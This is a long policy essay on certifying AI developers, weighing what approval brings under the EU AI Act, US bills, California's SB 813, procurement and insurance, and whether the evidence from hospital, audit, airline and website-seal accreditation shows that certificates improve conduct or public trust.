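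Airworthiness directives suggest a more usable set of penalties. A regulator could ban one dangerous use immediately, give the developer 30 days to fix a lesser fault and suspend the whole model only in an emergency. A developer that keeps its last approved version running can move customers back to it the same day, whereas an airline can't turn a 737 MAX into an older 737. Switching back won't help if the older version has the same fault.

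## What a certificate brings its holder

Losing an approval hurts its holder only if something depended on it. In 2005 the Joint Commission withdrew its accreditation from King/Drew Medical Center, a public hospital in Los Angeles with a record of serious lapses in care. The hospital stayed open for more than two years because it could still qualify for Medicare through government inspections. When it failed one of those inspections in August 2007, it stood to lose about $200 million a year in federal money, and its emergency room closed the same day.

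Medicare pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A certificate from an approved accreditor normally gives a hospital *deemed status*, which means the law treats it as meeting nearly all of those conditions without a routine state inspection. Hospitals may choose the state inspection instead, but most pay for accreditation, partly because some private insurers and state licensing agencies also want it.

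Only a registered audit firm can approve a listed company's accounts. In May 2024 the SEC barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado audit firm, over sham audits that affected more than 1,500 filings. Its clients then had to find new auditors before they could file valid annual accounts. Similarly, an airliner can't lawfully carry passengers without an airworthiness certificate.

An AI developer that lost its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could keep selling the same models, except to customers whose contracts required the certificate. Governments, insurers and courts could make certificates matter more by giving holders permission, legal protection or money.

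### Permission to sell in Europe

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must complete a *conformity assessment* before it sells a high-risk system. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The company then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system, the same mark used on toys and lifts. A large company that skips these steps risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can order the system off the market.

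The Act is much less strict about who does the checking. The table includes the dates that apply since the July 2026 amendment.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and most police and border work | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
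| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and many medical devices | Whoever already assesses the product, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Nobody; the Act requires no conformity assessment | August 2025 for the model rules, with enforcement from August 2026 |

A company that makes software for screening job applicants will assess that software itself, but an employer may take the CE mark to mean that an outside body did. A careful buyer can tell, because if a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit number follows the mark.

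Harmonised standards are especially valuable to makers of biometric systems because they allow self-assessment as well as bringing the usual presumption of compliance. But the only harmonised standard in use so far covers quality management, and self-assessment requires standards for the system itself. If those are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not written specifications to replace them, every such maker will need a notified body at once, creating a queue like the one Europe has already had for medical devices.

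A company that follows the standards escapes outside scrutiny, which is an odd reward. It would be reasonable if the standards were so precise that a company assessing itself could hardly pass by mistake, but the draft risk management standard is far less precise than that, since it lets each provider set its own limit for acceptable risk.

The deadline also gives companies a perverse incentive to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028, because systems already on the market are generally exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

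Signing the Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a weaker benefit than permission to sell. It makes their relationship with the regulator easier, because they can use the code to show that they meet their duties, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and kept the right to offer its models in Europe.

### Permission to release in the United States

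No American statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model, although the government may have moved towards requiring it without one. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) discusses a federal framework that officials had still not published in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Passing a secret test may help a developer release its model, but it can't do much for public trust, because outsiders can't tell what the test involved.

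Several bills would put approval into law. One, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), would bar advanced AI systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would also require the department to recommend permanent certification and licensing rules based on the test results. This order is sensible because the evidence would come before the rules.

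Three newer proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, which are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. The table shows what a developer stands to gain or lose under each of them and under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

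| Proposal | What passing brings | What failing or refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The right to deploy the system | No lawful deployment; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| MONITOR Act | Permission to release the model | No release |
| SAFE AI Act | Use inside the company, or release, after government evaluators have tested the model | A possible ban by the Commerce Secretary; civil penalties |
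| FRONTIER Act | No federal safety certificate, since the bill sets no binding safety standards | A possible ban if the government judges the model dangerous |

The fine in the first row comes from LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, less than 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion. Such a company might pay that to keep a popular model on sale, so the power to stop a release would probably influence it more than the fine.

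Who suffers from a slow review depends on whether the law requires approval for a model or only lets the government block it. Suppose the regulator is short of engineers and needs three months to examine a model. The developer has to wait if approval is required, but if the regulator can only block the model, the public may be using it for most of that time. Developers would therefore lobby for a better-staffed regulator if they needed approval, and would have little reason to otherwise.

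The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call its power to stop models a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months, so developers would face the threat of a ban long before there was a standard for them to meet.

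Some developers have asked for this kind of control. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". But established companies can gain from a licence that smaller rivals can't afford, as American doctors gained when medical schools closed after the Flexner Report. Their support is therefore weak evidence that licensing would benefit everyone else.

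The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws. The draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Relief from state law would be a large benefit to developers, and they would get it whether or not they passed a test. The Institute for Security and Technology warned about this in June in its comments on another federal proposal. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but evaluation methods and certified assessors will take years to build, so there might be a period with neither state laws nor a working system of evaluation.

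Under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an assessment has almost no consequences. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Call on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without common limits, signatories have no shared standard to fail. The companies got whatever good publicity the Call offered when they signed, before any testing under it had taken place.

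### California's certification shield

The early version of SB 813, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", offered protection in court. If a private body approved by the attorney general had certified an AI system, that would have been an *affirmative defence* to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. A defendant with such a defence wins even if the injured person proves everything they allege.

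California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates the effect with a company that buys certified AI for its self-driving vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public roads anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family's chances changed as legislators rewrote the bill:

- **March 2025.** The family could recover nothing from the developer or the company, because carelessness, even gross carelessness, is not intent.
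- **May 2025.** Certification only created a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer had taken due care. The family could overcome it with evidence to the contrary, such as emails in which engineers discussed the fault. The company that ran the vehicles had no protection.
- **September 2026, as enacted.** The fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court weighs it along with everything else.

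The final wording is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the fact of an audit. Whether a jury sees the auditor's findings will depend on the ordinary rules of evidence. The wording can't help anyone until California identifies some standards, which the state has until January 2028 to do. Under the text on GovBuddy, nobody is liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

A similar rule has applied to American hospitals for decades. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court heard the case of Dorrence Darling, a college football player who lost part of his leg after an accredited hospital put too tight a cast on it. The court let the jury consider the accreditor's standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done, but not as conclusive proof, and Darling won. AI developers should expect the same treatment. An audit standard can help a careful company defend itself in court,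 but a jury can also use it to identify what a careless company failed to do.

Courts could probably have considered AI audits without SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the early bill, told the committee that judges already consider a defendant's compliance with industry standards. If so, the enacted clause gives developers very little new. According to a Senate floor analysis, TechNet complained in January 2026, after the presumption had dropped out of the bill's official summary, that the plan "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was fair, although TechNet had also opposed the version with the presumption.

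### The arguments over legal protection

Supporters of the shield wanted developers to volunteer. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes a process that "rewards cooperation and early action" and gives developers more predictability than lawsuits do. The incentive would have been strong. A developer that expected to pay $40 million a year in negligence claims would spend several million on an audit that removed them, and would accept demanding conditions to pass it.

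But a liability shield also gives the developer less reason to take precautions after it is certified. Suppose a precaution would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of harm to other people. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the precaution. With full immunity, it would spend $2 million and save nothing, so it would probably act only if its certifier insisted or its reputation was at risk. The certifier would have to think of every worthwhile precaution itself, because the developer, which knows the system best, would have much less reason to look for them.

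The Judiciary Committee noticed that the early bill gave even worse incentives to companies that *use* AI. Because a company would lose its legal protection only for intentional misconduct, it would be safer in court if it never investigated the dangers of a certified system.

The bill allowed a certifier to withdraw a certificate from a developer that grew careless, and the attorney general to remove a bad certifier. But a coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that the developer's shield against lawsuits would hold while those procedures were under way, and the committee found no provision for how the attorney general would monitor certifiers beyond reading their annual reports and self-audits. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Those few would have been selling immunity from lawsuits,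 which is worth far more to a developer than a seal on a website, and a certifier that turned a developer away could have lost that customer to a competitor.

American law lets approval block lawsuits over some medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled against Charles Riegel, who had sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. It held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. Devices cleared through an easier review, which took about 20 hours, had no such protection. The early version of SB 813 would have offered similar protection in return for a private certificate, without setting a standard for how thorough the review had to be.

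Even a thorough review can be wrong, and the person injured as a result is left with nothing. Vaccine law offers one way to address this. Since the 1980s, US federal law has limited lawsuits against vaccine makers, but a small tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates people with recognised injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A similar fund for people harmed by certified AI could cover ordinary injuries, but it could hardly cover a disaster that hurt thousands of people at once.

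Securities law does better by protecting the people who rely on an audit instead of the company that bought it. If a company sells shares using false accounts, it is liable to the buyers even if it was careful, and the auditor can be liable too. An outside director can escape liability by showing that they had no reasonable ground to doubt the accounts the auditor had approved.

Applied to AI, this would give a hospital a defence if it used a certified model and had no reason to suspect a fault. The developer and the certifier would remain liable, so an injured patient could still sue them. Hospitals would prefer certified models, so developers would have a commercial reason to seek certificates, and their liability would give them a reason to remain careful afterwards. Some hospitals might stop asking questions once they saw a certificate, but the defence would fail if they ignored warning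 signs.

Congress may be moving away from liability shields altogether. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. A frontier developer facing such claims would have its own reason to want a thorough audit, which could find faults before a court did.

### Government contracts and insurance

A government can also reward certification by buying certified products. American agencies do this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP. A provider typically pays an accredited assessor to examine its security. Once the government has authorised the service, other agencies can rely on the same assessment, so a provider whose service is wanted by 20 agencies may avoid 19 separate reviews. AI developers that sell to agencies through the cloud are also subject to FedRAMP, but it covers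 the security of the service and very little of how a model behaves.

California has been more hesitant. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have created a purchasing standard for automated decision systems, saying that parts of it would disrupt existing technology projects and raise their costs. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to advise state agencies on buying AI, but legislators later removed that provision. Once California has designated assessors, an agency could still prefer bidders they have audited.

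Purchasing rules let an injured person keep every right to sue, which avoids the main problem with a legal shield. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive to seek certification. That is plausible for companies that sell AI tools to hospitals or city governments, but a few state contracts would matter much less to a frontier developer with a billion users, unless the federal government or several large states set the same condition.

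Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. AIUC is trying something similar by combining certificates with insurance for AI agents. Demand for such cover may grow because American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $150,000. If certified agents caused such losses half as often, the insurer could charge $75,000, and any certificate that cost less than $75,000 a year would pay for itself. Nobody has enough claims data yet to know whether certified agents are half as risky, so any discount is partly a guess.

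An insurer that pays for the failures of products it certified has a reason to be strict that ordinary certifiers lack. That reason weakens if the insurer passes most of the risk on to other insurers and keeps the certification fees. It also stops at the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million accident as in a billion-dollar catastrophe. It would therefore save nothing by requiring a precaution that reduced the catastrophe to the smaller accident, even though the public would benefit greatly.

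## Whether accreditation improves conduct and deserves trust

An insurer that offers a discount for certified AI agents expects them to cause fewer losses than other agents. They might, either because careful companies are more likely to apply for certification or because preparing for an inspection makes a company more careful. Either reason would justify the discount, but only the second would mean that certification improves conduct.

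Nobody has measured whether accreditation improves the conduct of AI developers. Studies of hospitals, audit firms, airlines and websites suggest that certificates alone often do little to improve conduct, and that outside inspections with consequences have done more.

### Accredited hospitals and their patients

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) is the largest American comparison. It covered 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that relied on state inspections. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. After six kinds of surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated them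 slightly lower (3.2 stars out of five against 3.4).

Lam and colleagues' data neither establish a mortality benefit from accreditation nor rule one out, so their conclusion that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. The gap of 0.4 percentage points is one death in every 250 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. If accreditation made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers had set a limit of 1.25% in advance because they were testing four main outcomes, and each additional test makes a chance finding more likely.

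The two groups of hospitals were also very different. About 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and only 28% had an intensive care unit, compared with 73% of those accredited by the Joint Commission. The researchers adjusted for size, location and patients' illnesses, but such adjustments can't account for every difference. More importantly, the study compares private accreditation with government inspection, so it can't show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

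Defenders of accreditation point to a much larger literature. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for American surgeons, counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four went against it. Counting articles is a weak method, because a hospital that improved after accreditation is more likely to write about it than one that didn't. Pellegrini argues more convincingly that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve.

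Hospital accreditation has a fairly good record on procedures. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies and found that accreditation was consistently associated with a better safety culture, closer adherence to recommended care and shorter stays. It found no link with patients' satisfaction, and the results on deaths conflicted. Some caution is warranted because Hussein works for the Saudi hospital accreditor. Only one of the 76 studies was a randomised trial, and 21 looked at a single hospital.

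*A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) also found just one randomised trial, from South Africa. Ten public hospitals began an accreditation programme and ten others served as controls. Compliance with the accreditor's standard rose sharply in the first group and did not change in the controls. But of eight measures of quality, only the nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved. Patient satisfaction, the completeness of medical records and cleanliness barely changed.

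Certification for show would produce results like these, but the trial is too weak to prove that this is what happened. The largest hospital dropped out. The researchers cut the follow-up short because the control hospitals wanted accreditation too. The researchers also abandoned four of the twelve planned measures, including newborn deaths and surgical wound infections.

Denmark later provided a better test when it made accreditation compulsory for family doctors and decided at random which municipalities would go first. *Does accreditation of general practice promote patient-reported quality of care?* (Riisgaard, Waldorff and colleagues, 2020) reports a January 2018 survey of 3,609 patients. Those in areas that had been through accreditation rated their care no better than those whose doctors were still waiting, and patients of recently accredited practices were slightly less satisfied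 with the practice. Because the order was random, better practices could not have chosen to go first. But none of the 16 standards was directly about patients' opinions, and a practice that failed risked only its reputation. Denmark ended the programme after one round, according to *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*.

In Mexico, only accredited hospitals could treat patients under a public insurance scheme and receive its money. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues followed public hospitals from 2000 to 2017 and found no overall improvement in quality (*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, 2024). One measure of bloodstream infections fell, but in one of their two analyses deaths at health ministry hospitals rose by about 1.3 per 1,000 discharges. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, so accreditation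 did not necessarily cause the increase.

Earlier interviews suggested that some Mexican hospitals had shared equipment or staff to pass inspections without improving. An inspector could approve a machine that would soon be moved to another hospital for its inspection. The hospitals had a strong financial incentive to get the certificate, but this did not necessarily encourage them to improve.

The South Korean evidence is more encouraging. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports fewer deaths from heart attacks and strokes after hospitals gained accreditation. Hospitals that met the standards for patient care also had lower death rates than those that didn't, which makes a real effect more plausible. But treatment for both conditions was improving anyway, and a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the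 effect of better treatment from that of accreditation.

### What changes while inspectors are present

The Joint Commission doesn't announce its inspections, so the week its inspectors arrive is close to random. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) therefore compares patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after it. The study covers 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

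In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate was 0.12 percentage points lower in inspection weeks, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points lower, or about one fewer death per 260. Given the margin of error, the true difference across all hospitals could be close to zero. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, only about five shuffles produced a drop as large as the real one.

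The death rate fell during inspections and returned to its usual level afterwards. The outcomes inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital, did not measurably improve. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suspect staff were more vigilant because somebody was watching.

These hospitals were accredited all year, so accreditation can't explain a difference that lasted one week. The result supports keeping evaluators inside an AI developer, as Anthropic has begun to allow, instead of having them visit once a year. The support is modest, because staff might get used to a permanent observer and relax again.

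Inspections can have a more lasting effect when the inspector can impose penalties. California's workplace safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but didn't. They reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The employers received no certificate, but they could be fined. This study and the Gujarat experiment, in which better-designed audits led factories to pollute less, are good evidence that outside checks can change conduct.

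### Audit firms that American inspectors could reach

Foreign companies listed in the United States must use auditors registered with the PCAOB, but for years some governments refused to admit its inspectors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't.

The auditors who were open to inspection warned more often than the others that a client might not survive, and they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, so the inspectable auditors were probably not better from the start. The effect appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

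The main weakness is that all three measures are indirect. An auditor who issues more warnings may be more honest or may be using them to cover for careless work. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared such measures with deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors had found in individual audits. Audits that carried a warning about the client's survival were more likely to be deficient. Several other common measures predicted deficiencies in the expected direction, so this finding weakens only part of Lamoreaux's evidence.

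Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) reached a similar conclusion to Lamoreaux's in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*. They studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. After the PCAOB first inspected an auditor, the auditor's work for these clients also improved, although the PCAOB had no authority over those audits. Auditors that wanted only to look good to the inspectors would have had no reason to improve audits the inspectors would never read.

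Investors seem to place more trust in companies whose auditors have been inspected. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* finds that non-American companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets after inspections of their auditors. The effect was larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. This is the clearest case in medicine, aviation or auditing of conduct and trust improving together. The investors also had money at stake, so they had more reason than most people to find out what the inspections involved.

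An inspection system has to stay strict to keep producing these benefits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may be under pressure to overlook problems at the largest firms. A drop in reported deficiencies doesn't show outsiders whether auditors have improved or inspectors have become less strict. Medicare conducts second inspections of accredited hospitals to answer this kind of question, but the PCAOB has no equivalent.

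### Airlines, website seals and the problem of who applies

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, keeps a register of airlines that have passed its safety audit (IOSA). IATA reported that in 2024 airlines on the register had 0.92 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.70 for other airlines. This comparison alone does not show that the audit nearly halves the risk.

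But the airlines on the register may be safer for reasons other than the audit. IATA requires its members to pass it, and they include most of the world's large international airlines, which tend to have newer aircraft and stricter national regulators. Suppose strong airlines have 0.8 accidents per million flights and weak ones 1.8, whether or not anyone audits them. If strong airlines operate 90% of the flights on the register and 10% of the flights off it, the accident rate will be 0.9 on the register and 1.7 off it. This is almost exactly the gap IATA reported, and it would appear even if the audit had no effect.

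A fairer study would compare each airline's accident rate before and after its first audit. Accidents are too rare for this to work well, since an airline with 100,000 flights a year and an average record would have one accident per decade. The register still helps passengers, and airlines choosing a partner, find the safer companies, but it isn't good evidence that the audit made those companies safer.

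Self-selection can also work in the opposite direction. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, studied the privacy seals that websites displayed in the 2000s to reassure visitors. Using automated tests for spam and harmful downloads, he found that sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than famous shops, which didn't need one, and TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it. Sites with seals from BBBOnline, a stricter issuer, were slightly more trustworthy than uncertified sites.

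Seals still influenced shoppers. Koray Özpolat and colleagues reported in 2013 that when an online shop showed a security seal to randomly chosen visitors, those visitors were more likely to complete a purchase than the ones who didn't see it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had failed to carry out its promised yearly checks in more than 1,000 cases, and the company settled.

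A cheap AI certificate with no real standard for passing could attract the least trustworthy developers, as TRUSTe's seal did. Outsiders could check for this problem by asking how many applicants an assessor has rejected. If it has rejected none after several years, either every applicant was excellent or the certificate is weak evidence that a developer can be trusted.

### How belief can outrun conduct

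Meyer and Rowan offered an explanation for this in their 1977 article, arguing that organisations often adopt the rules and departments that society expects but keep them separate from daily work. Sociologists call this *decoupling*. The people involved needn't be dishonest. A nurse may believe in the written procedure and still ignore it in an emergency because it doesn't fit. An inspector who wants to finish and a manager who wants to pass may both prefer not to look too closely.

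The accounting scholar Michael Power extended the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). As audits spread from company accounts to schools, hospitals and laboratories, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own system of controls instead of its work. Organisations then reshaped their work to make it easier to audit. An AI developer with tidy minutes from 40 risk meetings will look better in an audit than one whose best engineer spent months trying to break the model but kept poor notes, even though the second developer may be safer.

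Power's criticism applies well to ISO/IEC 42001, because it certifies a management system. But such certificates can still be meaningful. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American factories certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had reduced their toxic emissions more than similar uncertified factories, although the standard sets no limit on emissions. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which then had no outside audits or real penalties, were improving no faster than non-members. Factories choose whether to seek certification, so neither study is conclusive, but together they suggest that a process standard is more effective with an outside auditor.

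Even an audit done in good faith can create too much trust if people misunderstand it. The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what auditors deliver. In 1993, Brenda Porter used a survey of New Zealanders about auditors' duties to divide the gap into three parts. About 34% came from unreasonable expectations, 50% from standards that required less than people could reasonably expect, and 16% from auditors who fell short of existing standards.

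Parents who see a certificate on a chatbot that helps children with homework expect too much if they think the chatbot will never give a harmful answer. They can reasonably hope that someone has tested it with children's questions, but the standard may not require that test, and even if it does, the auditor may have skipped it.

Companies and regulators usually respond to the gap with disclaimers, such as URAC's statement that its accreditation does not certify an AI system's safety, or the notice that California must put on its register of auditors. Disclaimers can correct only unreasonable expectations. If the gap for AI resembles the one Porter found, about half of it will close only when the standards require more.

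### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 about AI *audit-washing*, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a product seem more trustworthy than it is. In an early example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced in January 2021 that an outside audit had supported its claims about fairness. The audit had examined only one use of the software, assessing people early in their careers, but customers could easily have taken the announcement as a verdict on the whole product.

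Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor has to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish results showing large disparities and keep using the tool. Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring decisions enough to fall under the law.

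Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them. In 2025 New York State's auditors re-examined 32 companies where the city had found one violation in total, and identified at least 17 possible violations.

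The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses the New York law as a warning, because the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The centre, an American civil liberties group, supports outside assessment but fears that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. All three faults come from the instructions lawmakers give auditors, so they can occur even when the auditors are honest.

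Bak-Coleman accuses the evaluators themselves more harshly, arguing that AEF-1, the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, makes captured evaluations look independent. Among other gaps, the rules require an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it evaluates, but don't expressly forbid that competitor to control it. In an invented example, the co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation firm with money from their father's charity. During an evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is a caricature, and Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a report. But accountants' independence rules exist so that nobody has to prove in each case that a conflict of interest affected the work.

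The forum has asked for more in public than its critics give it credit for. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside a developer should:

- have full control over what they write;
- not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, or have other significant business with them;
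- take no payment that depends on their findings;
- be open about their methods, their findings, the access they received and the terms of the work.

The letter also asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would make audit-washing much harder, since a company would need every evaluator to be lenient. The forum published the letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture's joint sales business with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business.

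An independent evaluation can still be too narrow. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York State's law on frontier AI, calls for outside assessors to do four jobs. They would check that the developer follows its own framework, which is all a compliance audit covers. They would also repeat the developer's tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough to manage the risks.

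### Whether certificates make people trust AI

People generally say they want AI to be certified. In 2023 researchers at the University of Queensland and KPMG reported on a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. Roughly three quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurance measures such as independent certification. KPMG sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. People who approve of certificates in a survey may also ignore them when choosing a product.

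The experimental evidence is less clear. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland and found that a certification label increased both trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. A year later, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues reported an online experiment in which seals generally made no difference, raising trust only among participants who already trusted the institution that issued the seal. Both studies used hypothetical systems, so neither shows what people would do with a real one.

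Wischnewski's result makes sense, because people can trust a seal only as much as they already trust its issuer. Few members of the public have heard of any AI evaluator. In Denmark, only 8% of the patients in Riisgaard's survey had heard of accreditation for family doctors, even after it had been compulsory for two years. A programme that so few people know about can't do much for public trust directly, however good it is.

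For now, AI certificates will probably matter most to professional buyers and insurers. The public could come to trust a seal much faster if it carried the name of a famous brand or a government agency, but the website seals show the risk of adding such a name before the checks behind the seal are sound.

### Competence and permission

Everything so far concerns whether a developer is competent and honest, which an assessor can investigate. Whether the developer should be allowed to build a technology that affects everyone is a political choice. Similarly, an examiner can test whether a doctor knows how to end a patient's life painlessly, but a legislature has to decide whether assisted dying is lawful.

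In 1978, when Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, 50.5% of voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum, and the reactor never started. The station had not failed an inspection, but many voters did not want the risk, however well engineers managed it.

An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 treated the two questions separately for AI. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Assessors could contribute to the scientific agreement, but even many clean audits would not amount to public consent.

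Some people think expert certification should be enough, without public participation. Passengers are safer because experts decide how strong a wing must be, rather than putting it to a vote. Elected legislatures already decide what companies may do, so developers are entitled to build, within the law, any technology that has not been banned. Public participation is also slow, and organised groups with time and money tend to dominate it. A panel of citizens would struggle to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

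This is convincing about methods, but less so about limits. Engineers can calculate how strong a wing has to be once someone has decided how many crashes are acceptable, and almost everyone agrees about that. People don't agree nearly as much about how much pandemic risk to accept for faster drug discovery. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas someone who never uses AI could still die in an epidemic that a model helped to start. Leaving AI to the market therefore can't be justified by saying that people who dislike the risk needn't buy the product.

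The experts' part of the work also involves political choices that are easy to miss. New York's hiring audits cover sex and race but not age or disability, and statistical expertise can't settle whether that is right. A 60-year-old applicant or one who uses a wheelchair would probably have noticed the omission immediately, so there are practical as well as democratic reasons to involve affected people early.

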